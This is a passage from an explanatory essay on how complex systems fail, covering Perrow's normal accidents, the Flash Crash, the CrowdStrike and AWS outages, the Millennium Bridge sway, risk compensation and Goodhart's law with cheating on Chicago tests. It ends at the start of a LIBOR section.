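If the devices fail independently, more than 25 will fail on the same day only about once in 150 years. If they are fully correlated, no devices fail on 999 days out of 1,000 on average, and all 10,000 fail on the remaining day. After two years, the owner of the fully correlated fleet would have a roughly even chance of never having seen a failure.

Slight correlations between failures matter in a large fleet because 10,000 devices form about 50 million pairs. When failures are independent, the number of failures becomes more predictable relative to fleet size as the fleet grows. But at a correlation of 0.01, the standard deviation of that number stays above three times its average, however large the fleet becomes.

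Very different patterns of failure can have the same correlation, so the formula does not show the owner how bad a bad day could be. A correlation of 0.01 could mean that about 110 devices fail together every eleventh day and none fail in between. It could also mean that devices fail independently on nearly every day, but that all 10,000 fail together about once in 100,000 days. A few years of records would show the clusters of 110 but would almost certainly not include a total failure. In the second case, an owner who estimated the correlation from those records would put it close to zero, as analysts of mortgage pools could have done during the housing boom.

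### Normal accidents and high reliability

Charles Perrow was more interested in parts that fail for different reasons and then affect one another. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), he classified systems by two properties. A system has interactive complexity if its parts can affect one another in ways its designers did not plan and its operators cannot see or quickly understand. It is tightly coupled if it has little slack and its steps must happen in a fixed order.

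A university is complex but loosely coupled, since trouble in one department rarely stops the others. A dam is tightly coupled but fairly simple. A nuclear power plant is both complex and tightly coupled, and Perrow argued that serious accidents in such systems are inevitable because small failures will eventually combine in a way nobody foresaw and spread before anyone understands them. He called these accidents "normal" because they follow from how the system is built, even if they are rare.

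Perrow doubted that better management could solve the problem. Operators of a complex system need the freedom to work out what is happening and improvise. Tight coupling leaves no time for that, so operators must follow orders and procedures exactly. He thought an organisation could not give operators that freedom and also demand strict obedience. He also warned that safety devices add complexity. At the Fermi reactor near Detroit in 1966, a metal plate that engineers had added as a safety measure came loose and blocked the coolant, and some of the fuel melted.

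A group at the University of California, Berkeley, including Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts, studied air traffic control, a nuclear power plant and the US Navy's aircraft carriers, all of which ran dangerous systems with very few accidents. The group called them high-reliability organisations. On the carriers, they found that the same crew could work in both of the ways Perrow thought incompatible. In quiet periods, orders came down through the ranks. During intense flight operations, decisions passed to whoever knew most about the problem, and even a junior sailor could stop a landing. Constant training made people likely to decide as their superiors would have wanted. The crews also checked one another's work.

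The political scientist Scott Sagan compared the two theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), using the history of American nuclear weapons. He chose a hard case for Perrow, because the weapons had never caused an accidental war or nuclear explosion. But he found many near misses in the records. During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, a guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing the fence, apparently a bear, and raised the alarm. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, faulty wiring turned that alarm into the signal for nuclear-armed fighters to take off, and someone had to drive out to the runway to stop them.

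Sagan concluded that the evidence fitted Perrow's theory better. He also found that secrecy and the wish to avoid blame had kept the military from learning from such incidents. La Porte replied that the two theories answered different questions and did not really compete.

Both theories are hard to test. The Berkeley group picked organisations for their good records, so it could not show that accident-prone organisations lacked the same habits. Perrow gave no measure of complexity or coupling, and he called accidents inevitable without saying how often they would happen, so little evidence could contradict him. His theory is more useful for asking which connections in a particular system leave no time to act.

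### The Flash Crash

On 6 May 2010, American share prices fell 5% to 6% in about four and a half minutes, then recovered nearly all of the loss over the next quarter of an hour. No news explained the fall. Staff from two US regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), jointly investigated it.

According to the CFTC and SEC's *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), the trouble began with the E-mini, a futures contract that tracks the S&P 500 index of large American companies. At 2:32 p.m. Eastern time, an asset manager began selling 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, through an automated program. The program was set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or how quickly the contracts sold.

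The program's flaw was that it set its selling pace by trading volume. The rule looks sensible because heavy trading usually means there are plenty of buyers, but traders who buy contracts and resell them seconds later also add to the volume. If they pass the same contracts back and forth, the program sells faster even though no new buyers have arrived. That afternoon, the market was already volatile and buy orders were thinning out.

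At first, high-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within seconds or less, bought some of the contracts. Other traders bought E-minis and sold the matching shares, which spread the fall from the futures market to the stock market. By 2:45:28, buy orders for fewer than 1,050 contracts remained, less than 1% of the number at the start of the day. An automatic safeguard at the exchange then stopped E-mini trading for five seconds. When trading resumed, prices steadied and soon began to rise.

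The pause did not cover individual shares, and many kept falling. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities went through at prices at least 60% above or below their 2:40 levels. Shares in the consulting firm Accenture fell from $39.98 to one cent in three minutes and were back at $39.51 a minute later.

CME Group (2010), which owns the exchange, objected to the focus on the asset manager, pointing out that the manager accounted for less than 5% of sales in the steepest three and a half minutes and sold more than half of its contracts while the market was rising. The regulators' figures are consistent with the second claim, with about 35,000 of the 75,000 contracts sold before the low point. But a share of volume understates the pressure from a seller who does not buy back. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, examined every E-mini trade in regular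 hours that day and on the three days before. The combined net holdings of high-frequency traders and other short-term intermediaries never exceeded 6,000 contracts, so they could hold at most about a sixth of the 35,000, and other buyers had to take the rest.

Kirilenko and colleagues also found that the high-frequency traders did not change their trading pattern as prices fell. If these traders made the crash worse, they did so by trading as they had on the three previous days, when the same behavior did no such harm. The study does not give the regulators' account fully independent support, because the regulators based part of that account on an early version of the study.

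Five years after the crash, CFTC (2015) accused Navinder Sarao, a London-based trader, of helping to create the conditions for it by spoofing, which means placing large orders and cancelling them before anyone can accept them. In 2016 he admitted contributing to the imbalance between sell and buy orders that day. His orders made up 20% to 29% of the sell side of the E-mini market, according to CFTC's *Federal Court in Chicago Orders U.K. Resident Navinder Singh Sarao to Pay* (2016).

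That is not an admission that he caused the crash. His program's orders were gone by 2:40, just before the steepest fall. Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016), in *The Flash Crash*, studied the orders millisecond by millisecond and found that imbalances between buy and sell orders as far from the market price as Sarao's had little or no link to later price movements. They thought it highly unlikely that he had caused the crash, and found the regulators' explanation consistent with the data. They could not rule out that some traders' programs had reacted to his orders, because those programs are secret.

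Aldrich and colleagues could compare the crash with a similar day without a disaster, which accident investigators often cannot do. On 9 August 2011, markets were under comparable stress and the exchange handled more messages than on any previous day, but prices did not collapse in the same way. Heavy message traffic alone is therefore a poor explanation for the crash.

It is also uncertain whether the five-second pause ended the fall. Reports of trades in a large fund that tracks the S&P 500 had been arriving later and later, and soon after the pause the reporting system began to mark them as delayed. Aldrich and colleagues think these marks may have brought traders back, though they call the idea preliminary.

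### The CrowdStrike update

Falcon, a program made by the American security company CrowdStrike, monitors computers for signs of attack. On Windows, part of it runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where an error can crash the whole machine. On 19 July 2024, an update to Falcon crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers and disrupted airlines, hospitals, hotels and supermarkets around the world, according to Techzine's *One expected input field too many was reason for Crowdstrike BSOD*.

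CrowdStrike can change what Falcon looks for without replacing the program, by sending out small files of matching rules. In February 2024 it released a version of Falcon that could handle a new kind of rule, meant to detect attacks through the channels Windows programs use to exchange data. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a mismatch in that version. The file that defined the new rules listed 21 inputs, but the program supplied only 20.

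For five months the mismatch did no harm, because every rule had a wildcard in the 21st place. A wildcard accepts any value, so the program never had to look the value up. According to CrowdStrike's *Executive Summary Root Cause Analysis Channel File 291* (2024), all 12 of the company's automated test cases used a wildcard there, as did the first rules it sent to customers, which worked as intended. The tests therefore could not reveal the flaw.

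One of the new rules sent out on 19 July required a specific value in the 21st entry of a list that had only 20. The program read whatever lay beyond the end of the list and used it as a memory address. The address was invalid, and Windows crashed.

CrowdStrike checked the new rules before releasing them, but the checking program compared them with the definitions file, which also listed 21 inputs, and so it passed them. The rule and the check shared one mistake, which made this a common-mode failure among the defences as well as among the computers. A bounds check, which stops code from reading past the end of a list, would have prevented the crash, and CrowdStrike added one six days later.

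The fault was simple and engineers found it quickly, so this was not much like the accidents Perrow had in mind. It caused worldwide disruption because so many machines ran the same program and received the same file without a staged rollout, in which a company sends an update to a small group first and waits before sending it to everyone else. If CrowdStrike had started with 1% of the affected computers and stopped there, about 85,000 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million.

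CrowdStrike sent out rules without a wait so that it could respond quickly to new attacks, since a computer that gets its update a day late is exposed for a day longer. But in this case even a short wait would probably have revealed the flaw, because a computer crashed the next time Windows notified Falcon of the relevant kind of activity. CrowdStrike now releases rules in stages and gives customers more control over when they receive them. By 29 July, about 99% of its Windows installations were online again.

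### The Amazon Web Services outage

Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents out computers, storage and databases to other organisations. Late on 19 October 2025, Pacific time, programs could no longer connect to its database service DynamoDB in Northern Virginia. heise online's *AWS Outage* reported that the disruption lasted more than 14 hours and also took the messaging service Signal offline for hours.

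According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*, the flaw was in the software that automatically manages DynamoDB's DNS records. DNS, the domain name system, translates a service's name into the numerical addresses of the machines that provide it. One program, the Planner, regularly writes a new plan for which machines should receive DynamoDB's traffic, and another, the Enactor, puts it into effect. AWS runs three copies of the Enactor in separate locations so that the others can keep working if one fails.

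An Enactor checks once, before it starts, that its plan is newer than the one in force. It normally finishes before the result of that check goes out of date. That night one Enactor was unusually slow, for reasons AWS does not give. Meanwhile, the Planner produced many newer plans, and a second Enactor applied one of them. The slow Enactor then reached DynamoDB's main regional address and overwrote the new plan with its old one. At the same time, the second Enactor's usual clean-up of outdated plans deleted the old plan, which was now in force, and with it every address for DynamoDB in the region.

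Engineers call such a flaw a race condition, because the outcome depends on which process acts first. The deletion also prevented any Enactor from applying another plan, so people had to repair the system by hand.

This accident fits Perrow's theory well. Each program did roughly what its designers intended, and the harm came from an unlikely order of events. AWS had added the extra Enactors for safety, but they made it possible for one Enactor to overwrite another's work. Still, the outage does not seem inevitable. If each Enactor had rechecked the age of its plan at the moment of writing, the old plan would probably not have replaced the new one.

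Engineers identified the DNS problem within 50 minutes and restored the records by 2:25 a.m., a little over two and a half hours after the outage began. The disruption continued for another 12 hours, mainly because of problems in connected services.

EC2, the service that rents out virtual computers, uses a management program that holds a lease on each physical server and checks on the server every few minutes. The check depends on DynamoDB, so the leases gradually expired during the outage. Virtual computers already running kept working, but EC2 could not start new ones on a server without a lease. When DynamoDB came back, the program tried to renew leases across the whole fleet, but the queue was so long that many attempts timed out and had to be queued again. AWS, which calls this "congestive collapse", had no established recovery procedure, and engineers tried several remedies before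 they limited incoming work at 4:14 a.m. and restarted some of the management machines. All the leases were back by 5:28.

That left a backlog of network settings, and many new virtual computers started before theirs had arrived. Health checks on AWS's load balancers, which spread traffic across machines, then failed even where the equipment was working. The system took this equipment out of service and put it back whenever the next check succeeded. The constant switching overloaded the health checks, so the system removed even more capacity. The automatic removal was meant to protect the service but was making the shortage worse, as the power cuts that hit gas supplies had done in Texas. At 9:36 engineers turned it off.

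AWS switched off the Planner and the Enactors worldwide until it could fix the race condition. It also planned to cap how much capacity a load balancer can lose through failed health checks, and to slow incoming work when a queue grows long. Both measures loosen the coupling between parts, but a cap can keep faulty machines in service, and slowing incoming work makes customers wait. AWS had already tested EC2 at large scale, but it is now adding tests of the recovery process that collapsed, because the system rarely has to renew so many leases at once in ordinary operation.

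## Users who change the system they use: the Millennium Bridge and risk compensation

In the Texas freeze and the AWS outage, parts of a system reacted to one another and made a shortage worse. The people who use a system can have the same effect when they adjust to how it behaves, because their adjustments change the conditions it operates under.

### Opening day

The Millennium Bridge, a 333-metre footbridge over the Thames in London, opened on 10 June 2000. Up to 100,000 people crossed it that day, as many as 2,000 at a time, according to Ingenia's *Stabilising the London Millennium Bridge*, an account by two engineers from Arup, the engineering firm that helped design the bridge. When the deck was crowded, it swayed from side to side. The sway died down whenever the crowd thinned or people stopped walking. Otherwise, it grew until many people could no longer walk properly and held on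 to the balustrades. The bridge closed on 12 June and did not reopen until February 2002.

Nothing had broken, and the deck's up-and-down movement stayed within the limits Arup had predicted. Before 2000, engineers paid little attention to sideways loads from walkers. Belykh, Bocian and colleagues explain in *Emergence of the London Millennium Bridge instability without synchronisation* (2021) that a walker's sideways push is only about a tenth as strong as the downward push, and that engineers assumed the sideways pushes of people walking out of step would have a negligible effect.

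Arup studied people walking on moving platforms in two university laboratories, then ran crowd tests on the bridge, starting with 100 people in July 2000. In *Vibration of the London Millennium Footbridge*, Newland, an independent adviser to the trust that was the bridge's main funder, describes a later test on the north span. People walked back and forth at a pace chosen to match the span's natural sway, and the engineers gradually added more walkers. The deck's sideways acceleration rose only slightly until 166 people were walking, then rose sharply, and the engineers had to stop the test. The span could hold perhaps 700 people.

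### Walkers as negative dampers

From these tests Arup worked out how hard each walker pushed the deck sideways, on average, in time with its movement:

*F* = *kV*

Here *V* is the deck's sideways velocity and *k* is a constant, about 300 newton-seconds per metre. On a deck moving at 0.1 metres per second, each walker adds about 30 newtons, roughly 4% of an adult's weight. The push acts in the direction the deck is already moving.

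Damping does the opposite. Any structure loses energy as it moves, through friction and in the material itself, and this resists the motion with a force of about *CV*, where *C* measures how strongly the bridge is damped. If *N* people all walked at the middle of a span, the total force resisting the sway would be:

*CV* − *NkV* = (*C* − *Nk*)*V*

Each walker therefore cancels a fixed amount of the bridge's damping, which is why engineers call walkers negative dampers. Sway dies away while *C* is larger than *Nk*, but grows once *Nk* is larger, because the crowd then puts in more energy than the bridge can lose.

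People near the ends of a span count for less. The deck moves less there, so they push less, and each push also has less effect on the span as a whole. A factor μ corrects for this. It is 1 if everyone is at the point of greatest movement and 0.5 if people are spread evenly along a span that sways in a simple curve. Engineers usually state damping as a fraction *c* of critical damping, the amount that would just stop a structure from swinging back and forth at all. For a span with a natural frequency of *f* sways per second and an effective moving mass of *M*, *C* equals 4π*cfM*. Setting the walkers' total equal to the bridge's damping gives Arup's formula for the critical number of people, which Low and Burnton, in *Footbridge Design for Synchronous Lateral Excitation*, write as:

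*N*<sub>L</sub> = 4π*cfM* / (μ*k*)

Belykh and colleagues' simulations use an effective mass of 113,000 kg and a frequency of 1.035 sways per second, which is close to the north span's. The damping is less certain. Newland says the original damping was typically 1% of critical or less, for which the formula gives a critical crowd of at most 98. The simulations use a value equivalent to 2%, which gives 195. The observed 166 lies between the two and would require damping of 1.7%. The formula therefore gives the right order of magnitude but isn't precise enough to establish whether 120 people are safe. Low and Burnton, who both worked for Arup, admit that designers are unlikely to know a bridge's own damping with much confidence.

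The formula is better at explaining how sudden the change was. If 166 is the threshold and the other inputs are right, a sway would halve about every 31 seconds with 132 people and double in the same time with 200.

The size of the sway does not appear in the formula because doubling the sway quadruples both the energy the crowd puts in and the energy the bridge loses, so their ratio stays the same. Low and Burnton add that in the tests the sway did not always start as soon as the crowd passed the critical number. Something else, possibly wind, might have to set the deck moving first, so a bridge could carry a dangerous crowd for a while without swaying noticeably.

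### Why a quiet record proved little

Arup's engineers concluded that a bridge's good behaviour with smaller crowds "is not a guide to its future performance" once the critical number of people is on it. The bridge's safe record, like that of Ariane 4's flights, does not include the condition that matters. A bridge that carries 100 people at a time for 20 years may have had millions of safe crossings without ever having 166 people on it at once.

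The innovative design was not to blame either. According to Arup's technical paper on the problem, *The London Millennium Footbridge* (Dallard, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2001), the same thing could happen on any bridge with a sideways frequency below about 1.3 cycles per second, given enough people. It had already happened in 1975, when someone filmed the Auckland Harbour Bridge, a large conventional road bridge in New Zealand, swaying as a crowd of demonstrators walked across. Belykh and colleagues list about 30 cases, including a German footbridge reported in 1972, a bridge in Chester full of spectators at a rowing regatta in 1977, and a new footbridge in Paris in 1999, a year before London's.

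Few practising engineers knew of these cases, because hardly anyone had published them. This resembles Turner's incubation period, except that the warnings were scattered across several countries rather than held in one organisation's files. Nobody died on the Millennium Bridge, but swaying can cause a deadly panic. In 2010 hundreds of people died in a stampede on a crowded bridge in Cambodia after it began to move.

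### The repair

Arup considered two remedies. One was to make the bridge so stiff that no sideways frequency was low enough for walkers to excite. The centre span's lowest frequency was 0.49 cycles per second, and it would have had to rise almost threefold. Because frequency rises with the square root of stiffness, the span would have had to be about nine times as stiff, or more than ten times allowing for the weight of the extra steel. Stiffening it that much would have spoiled the slender design.

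Arup chose the other remedy, more damping. Engineers fitted 37 viscous dampers, which work like the shock absorbers on a car, and more than 50 tuned-mass dampers, which are heavy weights on springs that absorb the motion. Most of the weights guard against vertical movement, which had not been a problem but might have become one. The target for sideways movement was 15% to 20% of critical damping. Because the critical number of people is proportional to damping, going from 1% to 20% raises it twentyfold. With the inputs used above, the critical number for the north span would be nearly 2,000, far more people than fit on it.

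Arup designed the repair for two people per square metre. The density at the busiest moments of opening day was 1.3 to 1.5. Above about 1.8, people are too tightly packed to walk normally, and they push the deck less. The repair therefore does not depend on anyone counting the people on the bridge, since a crowd big enough to reach the threshold could hardly walk. When 2,000 people crossed three times at different speeds on 30 January 2002, the deck's acceleration was typically less than a sixth of the agreed limit. The work cost about $7 million, according to *Lateral Pedestrian Excitation of Footbridges* (2005).

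### Did people fall into step?

The formula describes how hard people push, but not why. Arup's explanation was that people find it more comfortable to walk in time with a slightly swaying deck, so they match their steps to it and push at the moments that add to the sway. Strogatz, Abrams and colleagues (2005), in *Crowd synchrony on the Millennium Bridge*, turned this idea into a mathematical model. It treats walkers as oscillators with slightly different natural rhythms, like fireflies that come to flash together. In a small crowd the rhythms stay scattered and the pushes largely cancel. Above a critical number, some walkers fall into step with the deck, which makes it sway more and draws in others. The model gave a critical number of about 160, close to the test result, and reproduced Arup's finding that the force grows in proportion to the deck's velocity. It became a standard textbook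 example of synchronisation.

Four days after the bridge opened, the physicist Brian Josephson wrote that the problem came from people trying to keep their balance, as when several people stand up at once in a small boat, and had little to do with walking in step. *Lateral excitation of bridges by balancing pedestrians* (Macdonald, 2009) showed how this could happen by modelling a walker as an upside-down pendulum, kept upright mainly by where the walker puts each foot. The modelled walker never changes pace but on average still adds energy to the sway, even if the deck moves at a different frequency from the steps.

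Sideways pushes from people walking out of step don't fully cancel when the deck is moving. To explain why, Belykh and colleagues imagine two walkers who put a foot down at the same moment, one pushing left and the other pushing equally hard to the right. If the deck then slides left, the leg pushing left leans further and pushes harder, while the leg pushing right becomes more upright and pushes sideways less. This leaves a small net force to the left, the direction in which the deck is already moving.

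They tested the idea with three simulated crowds. Walkers in the first could not change the timing of their steps, those in the second could change it slightly, and those in the third had a strong tendency to fall into step. The team added people to each crowd one at a time, and large swaying began at about the point where the total damping fell below zero. Any synchrony came afterwards. One of the team, Allan McRobie, had also co-written the 2005 paper. An earlier study of the third model had supported the synchronisation theory, with some caveats, but it had started each simulation with a fixed crowd already on the bridge, which made it harder to see whether the swaying or the synchrony came first.

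Observations on real bridges also favour balance as the cause. Crowds leaving a balloon festival made the Clifton Suspension Bridge in Bristol sway at two frequencies at once, and neither matched the average walking pace. The Millennium Bridge's centre span swayed 0.49 times per second, about half the rate at which people normally rock from side to side as they walk. Few people would slow down that much to stay in step. Low and Burnton report that walkers at that frequency kept a normal rhythm and followed a snaking path, as people do on a ship.

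The evidence for synchrony is weaker. Footage from opening day shows people's heads and shoulders rocking together, but these would move with the deck however people walked. On a Japanese footbridge, researchers estimated from video that at most 20% of the crowd walked in time with the sway. The test with 166 people can't show whether walkers synchronize unprompted, because the engineers had told everyone to walk at the span's own rhythm.

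The critics' argument has weaknesses too. For most of the bridges they surveyed, "no evidence" of synchrony may only mean that nobody measured footsteps. Whether their simulated walkers add or remove energy depends on the frequency and on whether people balance relative to the moving deck or the still ground, and the critics have only limited laboratory evidence about which one people use. Balance still better explains how the sway starts, since it also covers cases where the frequencies don't match. Synchrony may well add to a sway that is already large.

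The answer matters to future designers because, if crowds could only excite a bridge by falling into step, a bridge with a very low natural frequency would be safe without dampers. Belykh and colleagues call designing on that assumption potentially dangerous. Arup's repair works whatever causes the push, because extra damping resists it.

### Spending a safety gain

Users can also respond to a safer system by taking more risks. This is called risk compensation, and most of the research on it concerns cars.

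Suppose a device cuts the chance of dying in a given crash by 20%. If drivers feel safer and have 10% more crashes, driver deaths fall by 12% instead of 20%, because 0.8 × 1.1 = 0.88. A 25% increase in crashes would cancel the benefit. Pedestrians get no protection from the device, so any extra crashes only add to their risk.

From the mid-1960s the US government required new cars to have seat belts, padded dashboards, steering columns that collapse in a crash, and other safety devices. Engineering studies implied that road deaths would have been 20% higher without them. In *The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation*, the American economist Sam Peltzman (1975) claimed that the rules had not reduced road deaths overall. He fitted a statistical model to deaths from 1947 to 1965, using factors such as income, speed, drinking and the number of young drivers, and projected it forward. Actual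 deaths were about as high as the model predicted without the rules. His data over time suggested that fewer people in cars had died but more pedestrians had, as one would expect if protected drivers took more risks. His comparison of states did not show that pattern.

Peltzman's conclusion depends on a forecast of what would have happened without the rules, and that forecast is sensitive to modelling choices. Graham and Garber (1984), in *Evaluating the Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation*, found that changing the mathematical form of his equation changed the result from no lives saved to a substantial number. Drivers also seem unlikely to have compensated for a collapsible steering column that most of them had never noticed.

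A study of taxis in Munich came closer to an experiment. Aschenbrenner and Biehl (1994), in *Improved Safety through Technical Measures?*, followed a fleet of taxis that were the same except that only some had anti-lock brakes. These brakes stop the wheels from locking, so a driver can still steer while braking hard. Over three years the fleet had 747 accidents, and the cars with anti-lock brakes had slightly more than their share, though the difference could have been chance. Hidden instruments recorded more extreme braking in these cars. Observers who rode as passengers, without knowing which brakes a taxi had, noted sharper cornering and more near-conflicts with other traffic.

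The drivers seem to have cancelled out the whole safety gain, but they worked for one company and had good reason to hurry. When the company later made drivers pay part of the repair costs and threatened to dismiss those with bad records, accidents fell. In *An investigation of behavioural adaptation to airbags and antilock brakes among taxi drivers* (1997), Sagberg, Fosser and Sætermo found that Oslo taxis with anti-lock brakes followed the car in front more closely, but they found no such change with airbags.

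Seat belts have had much less effect on how people drive. American states began requiring drivers to wear them at different times from 1984 on, so researchers could compare states before and after the laws. Cohen and Einav (2003), in *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior and Traffic Fatalities*, used these differences to separate the effect of wearing a belt from that of being a careful driver, since people who choose to wear belts may be more careful anyway. More belt use reduced deaths overall, although by less than the federal road safety agency had assumed. If belts made drivers reckless, we would expect more pedestrians and cyclists to die, but the study found no significant increase. The gap between the two estimates is therefore weak evidence of compensation, because it could also arise if the laws mainly persuaded people who were less likely to crash.

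In *Risky business* (2000), the American road safety researcher James Hedlund suggests four questions that help explain these differences: whether people notice a safety measure, whether it affects them, whether they have anything to gain by changing their behaviour, and whether they are free to change it. A taxi driver feels anti-lock brakes at every hard stop, earns more by driving faster and chooses the speed. An airbag does nothing until a crash. A seat belt is noticeable but does not make the car stop sooner or corner better, and most people probably forget about it after a few weeks. Compensation is therefore likely to be largest where a measure improves performance in a way people can feel and use, and where they earn more by using it.

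### A threshold and a slow leak

A taxi driver who responds to better brakes by following more closely does not improve the brakes further, so the response does not reinforce itself. It cancels anywhere from none to all of the benefit, and the loss grows as more drivers adapt. On the bridge, each push increases the sway that produces the next push, and the outcome changes completely at one crowd size. The same distinction matters when people game a measure or when users' approval shapes an AI model.

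It also affects how much a trial can reveal. If drivers offset half the benefit of a new device by taking more risks, accident records from a few thousand cars should show a smaller gain than engineers predicted, provided there are enough crashes to count. But a trial of the Millennium Bridge with 100 people would have shown an almost steady deck.

The bridge lost damping gradually as the crowd grew. With 83 people on the north span, half the critical number, a sway would have taken twice as long to die away as on an empty span, and with 149 people about ten times as long. Engineers could have nudged the deck with 50 people on it, then with 100, and measured how quickly the sway died away each time. They could then have extended a straight line through the two measurements to estimate the crowd size at which the sway would not die away at all. But they would have had to know that walkers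 affect damping, which hardly any bridge designer did in 2000.

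## Measures that fail once much depends on them

People adjust their behaviour to how others judge them. An organisation that can't observe its real goal directly, such as how much pupils have learned, usually relies on a proxy measure instead, such as a test score. The latent flaw in every proxy measure is that it can rise without the goal rising. A pupil's score goes up if she learns more mathematics, but also if she sees the questions beforehand. The flaw is harmless while nobody gains from raising the score dishonestly. The trigger is a stake that someone later attaches to the score, such as a bonus for teachers or a threat to close the school.

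In the 1970s the American psychologist Donald Campbell observed that people in the Chicago area distrusted the vote counts but trusted the census, although officials guarded the vote far more closely. He thought people were right. Jobs, money and power had always depended on votes, which created pressure to corrupt the count, whereas political decisions had hardly used the census until recently.

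### Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

In the early 1970s central banks began setting targets for the quantity of money, hoping to control inflation. There are several ways to count money, and each country tended to choose the one that had tracked national income most steadily. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down. That July, at a conference in Sydney, the British economist Charles Goodhart said that a pattern found in past data "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The Reserve Bank of Australia traces the first reference to Goodhart's law to the paper he gave there on British monetary policy.

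In a first-person account reposted as *Goodhart’s law* (2018), Goodhart called his law a "humorous, throwaway line" based on limited observation. The oil shock and other upheavals of 1973 and 1974 could have weakened all the relationships, but he was struck that the measures chosen as targets broke down most. This pattern is weaker evidence for the law than it seems, because a measure with the best record out of several has probably had some luck and would tend to do worse afterwards even if nobody had made it a target.

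Campbell wrote that the more people use a number to make social decisions, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures" and the more likely it is "to distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) note in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* that this principle, known as Campbell's law, arguably came before Goodhart's.

Goodhart's original statement is about lost information, since a number that used to predict something stops predicting it. Campbell added that the activity being measured also gets worse. One of his examples was police departments judged by the share of crimes they solved. A burglar caught in the act could get a lighter sentence by confessing to more unsolved burglaries, perhaps including some he had not committed. This made the figures less accurate and the courts less just. The popular wording, "When a measure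 becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", leaves out the harm to the activity. FORRT's *Goodhart’s Law* attributes that wording to a 1997 article by Marilyn Strathern.

Nearly half a century after the Sydney conference, Goodhart helped put his remark into mathematical form in *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning* (Hennessy and Goodhart, 2023). Hennessy and Goodhart consider a formula that scores people from several figures, each with its own weight. If the cost of falsifying a figure rises with the square of the change, doubling the figure's weight doubles how much people falsify it. The resulting error in the score quadruples, because both the change and its weight have doubled.

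If the scorer knows how much effort falsification takes, the scorer can estimate how much people will exaggerate and subtract that amount. People still have to exaggerate, even though they all gain nothing from the effort, because the scorer would subtract the same amount from an honest person's score and make it too low.

### How a bonus moves effort

A bonus can do harm even if nobody cheats. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) models a worker who divides time between tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. Its main example is a proposal to pay teachers by their pupils' test scores. The tests cover basic skills but not curiosity, creative thinking or good writing.

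Suppose a teacher on a fixed salary spends 20 hours a week on tested skills and 20 on other skills. The school then starts paying a bonus for test scores. For every $3 the bonus adds to the reward for an hour of teaching tested skills, the teacher spends four more hours a week on them and two fewer on other skills. Pupils need both, so the product of the two numbers of hours is a rough measure of the value of their education.

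| Bonus per hour of test teaching | Hours on tested skills | Hours on other skills | Value of education |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 20 | 20 | 400 |
| $7.50 | 30 | 15 | 450 |
| $15 | 40 | 10 | 400 |
| $30 | 60 | 0 | 0 |

A small bonus helps, because the teacher works longer and the pupils still learn enough of everything else. At $15, the teacher works ten hours more than at the start but the pupils are no better off. At $30, their education is worthless by this measure, yet test scores are higher than ever. A school board that sees only the scores would think each increase in the bonus had worked.

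Holmstrom and Milgrom's starkest result assumes that workers on fixed pay don't mind how they split their time between a measured task and an unmeasured one. Even the smallest bonus for the measured task then makes them abandon the other. If the unmeasured task is essential, the best contract is a fixed wage. Holmstrom and Milgrom use this to explain why homeowners rarely pay builders extra for finishing on time, though commercial clients often do. Commercial buildings are more standardised, so the client can check the quality as well as the finishing date.

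Many teachers care about more than the test, so the gradual version in the table is probably closer to a real school. In either version, the case for a bonus on one task weakens as the other tasks get harder to measure. Holmstrom and Milgrom also suggest giving the easily measured tasks to one person, with strong incentives, and the rest to another, with steadier pay.

### Cheating in Chicago

Some teachers raised their pupils' test scores by cheating. In *Rotten Apples* (2003), the economists Brian Jacob and Steven Levitt examined Chicago pupils' answers to every question of a standardized test, for grades 3 to 8, between 1993 and 2000. They looked for two signs of cheating by teachers or school administrators. One was a large jump in a class's scores, followed by little progress or a decline the next year. The other was an unlikely pattern of answers, such as a block of identical answers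 from many pupils, or pupils who got hard questions right and easy ones wrong.

Either sign can have an innocent explanation, since a good teacher can produce a large jump and pupils who have practised the same topic may give similar answers. In most classes the two signs were almost unrelated, but among the classes with the most suspicious answers, unusual jumps and reversals suddenly became much more common. Jacob and Levitt used this excess to estimate that serious cheating took place in at least 4% to 5% of classes a year. They could not tell whether someone had altered the answer sheets or given pupils the answers.

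In 1996 the school system's new leaders made the test far more important, particularly for low-achieving pupils. Schools with poor results risked probation, and pupils with low scores might have to repeat a year. Cheating then rose sharply in low-achieving classes but not in average or better ones. It was also less common in classes where cheating was harder, such as those with two grades taking different tests at the same time. Similar teachers had given similar tests before 1996, so the higher stakes are the most plausible cause.

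Chicago's schools then let Jacob and Levitt test their method, as described in *Catching Cheating Teachers* (2002). The two economists chose about 120 classes to take another version of the test under closer supervision, three to four weeks after the first. Scores fell sharply in the classes they suspected of cheating. Classes with large gains but ordinary answer patterns kept almost all their gains, as did classes chosen at random. The school system began investigating 29 classrooms.

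Before that, Jacob and Levitt knew of only one case in ten years in which the system had disciplined anyone for cheating on this test. Goodhart had made the related point that officials may overlook manipulation because they also want to report that they met the target.

Cheating accounted for only a small part of Chicago's rising scores, no more than 10% according to an early draft of the study reported by The Chicago Reporter. That draft found cheating in about 2% of classes, so the true share may be higher. But Jacob and Levitt cite research showing that much of the gain from high-stakes testing did not carry over to other tests of the same skills. Legal coaching for one test may therefore have distorted the scores more than fraud did.

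### LIBOR

The test in Chicago was supposed to be independent, but people with a stake in the results could tamper with it. With LIBOR, the London Interbank Offered Rate, the people with a stake in the rate supplied the numbers used to set it.

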